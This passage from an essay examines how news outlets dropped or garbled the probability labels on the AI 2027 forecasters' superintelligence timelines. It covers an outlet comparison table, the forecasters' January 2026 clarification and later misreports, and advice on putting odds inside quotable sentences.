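- A second Croatian site dropped the caveat altogether in Bug.hr's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*. Its headline says that Kokotajlo predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027, which he never did.

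| Outlet | 2027 was "most likely" | Some authors expected later | Timelines were already longer than 2027 | Superintelligence in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Examiner | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Antena 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dnes.bg | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| tportal | yes | no | yes | yes |
| HotNews.ro | reworded | no | no | yes |
| Bug.hr | no | no | no | yes |

Every outlet kept the number, but fewer than half of the rewrites kept its whole label, and shorter versions dropped more of it. Five retellings are too few to estimate a rate. The subheading of TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) moves the "doomer scenario" to 2030, a date the Guardian's article does not give for it. The subheading of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) describes Kokotajlo as rethinking the timeline for "Humanity's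 End", although the new forecast gave no date for that.

Research on health news suggests that the text journalists work from has a lot of influence on what they write. Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the journal articles behind them and the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated the advice in the article, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. The study could not prove that the releases caused the difference, but they are the obvious explanation, and they are the part of the process that researchers control.

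### The January 2026 clarification

AI Futures Project responded to the coverage that month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists three kinds of error in the press. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a new figure of a different kind. And several treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site was using Lifland's inputs.

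The second error is easy to make because the project publishes three summaries, each as a year: the mode, the median, and the date produced by setting every input to its median. The last can differ a good deal from the median of the simulations.

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* is a careful article, but its dates don't match the delay it reports. It called 2027 the "most likely year", quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of around 2030 and mentioned his uncertainty. It then set 2027 beside the new model's 2034 for superintelligence and described the change as a delay of about three years, though those dates are seven years apart.

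The clarification compares forecasts of the same milestone, an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Lifland's median had earlier moved much further in the other direction, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in mid-2022 and 2038 at the start of 2024. Some of the older entries are marked as reconstructions. Kokotajlo's "2070" for 2018, for example, is a rough inference from the 30% chance he gave for 2040.

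The authors accepted part of the blame. They called the comparison wrong "but tricky", because they had not displayed their old medians or new modes prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. In the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they said they had written to each publication's contact address. One replied and denied that anything was wrong. A commenter with experience of such disputes advised writing to the reporters and their editors instead.

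The correction spread less widely than the error. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Neither year was his median, and the article presented a nine-month-old change as news. By then he had moved his forecasts earlier again.

Labels can also draw the opposite complaint, that they obscure the warning. After the forecasters' November 2026 update, Wennerberg (2026) wrote in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the threat was buried in "dry qualifiers" and that protesters' posters at least made the point clearly. His own summary says that the superhuman AI researcher "will, on our current path, occur sometime in 2027". This keeps the condition but omits the probability, so a forecast with a large chance of a later date becomes a statement about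 what will happen.

Budescu's readers understood "very likely" better when the percentage was in the same sentence, and this would probably help readers of timeline forecasts too. A journalist can easily cut a disclaimer under a table, but cutting the odds from a sentence such as "we see an even chance of this by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a one in ten chance that it takes until after 2035" is harder because it would leave no sentence to quote.
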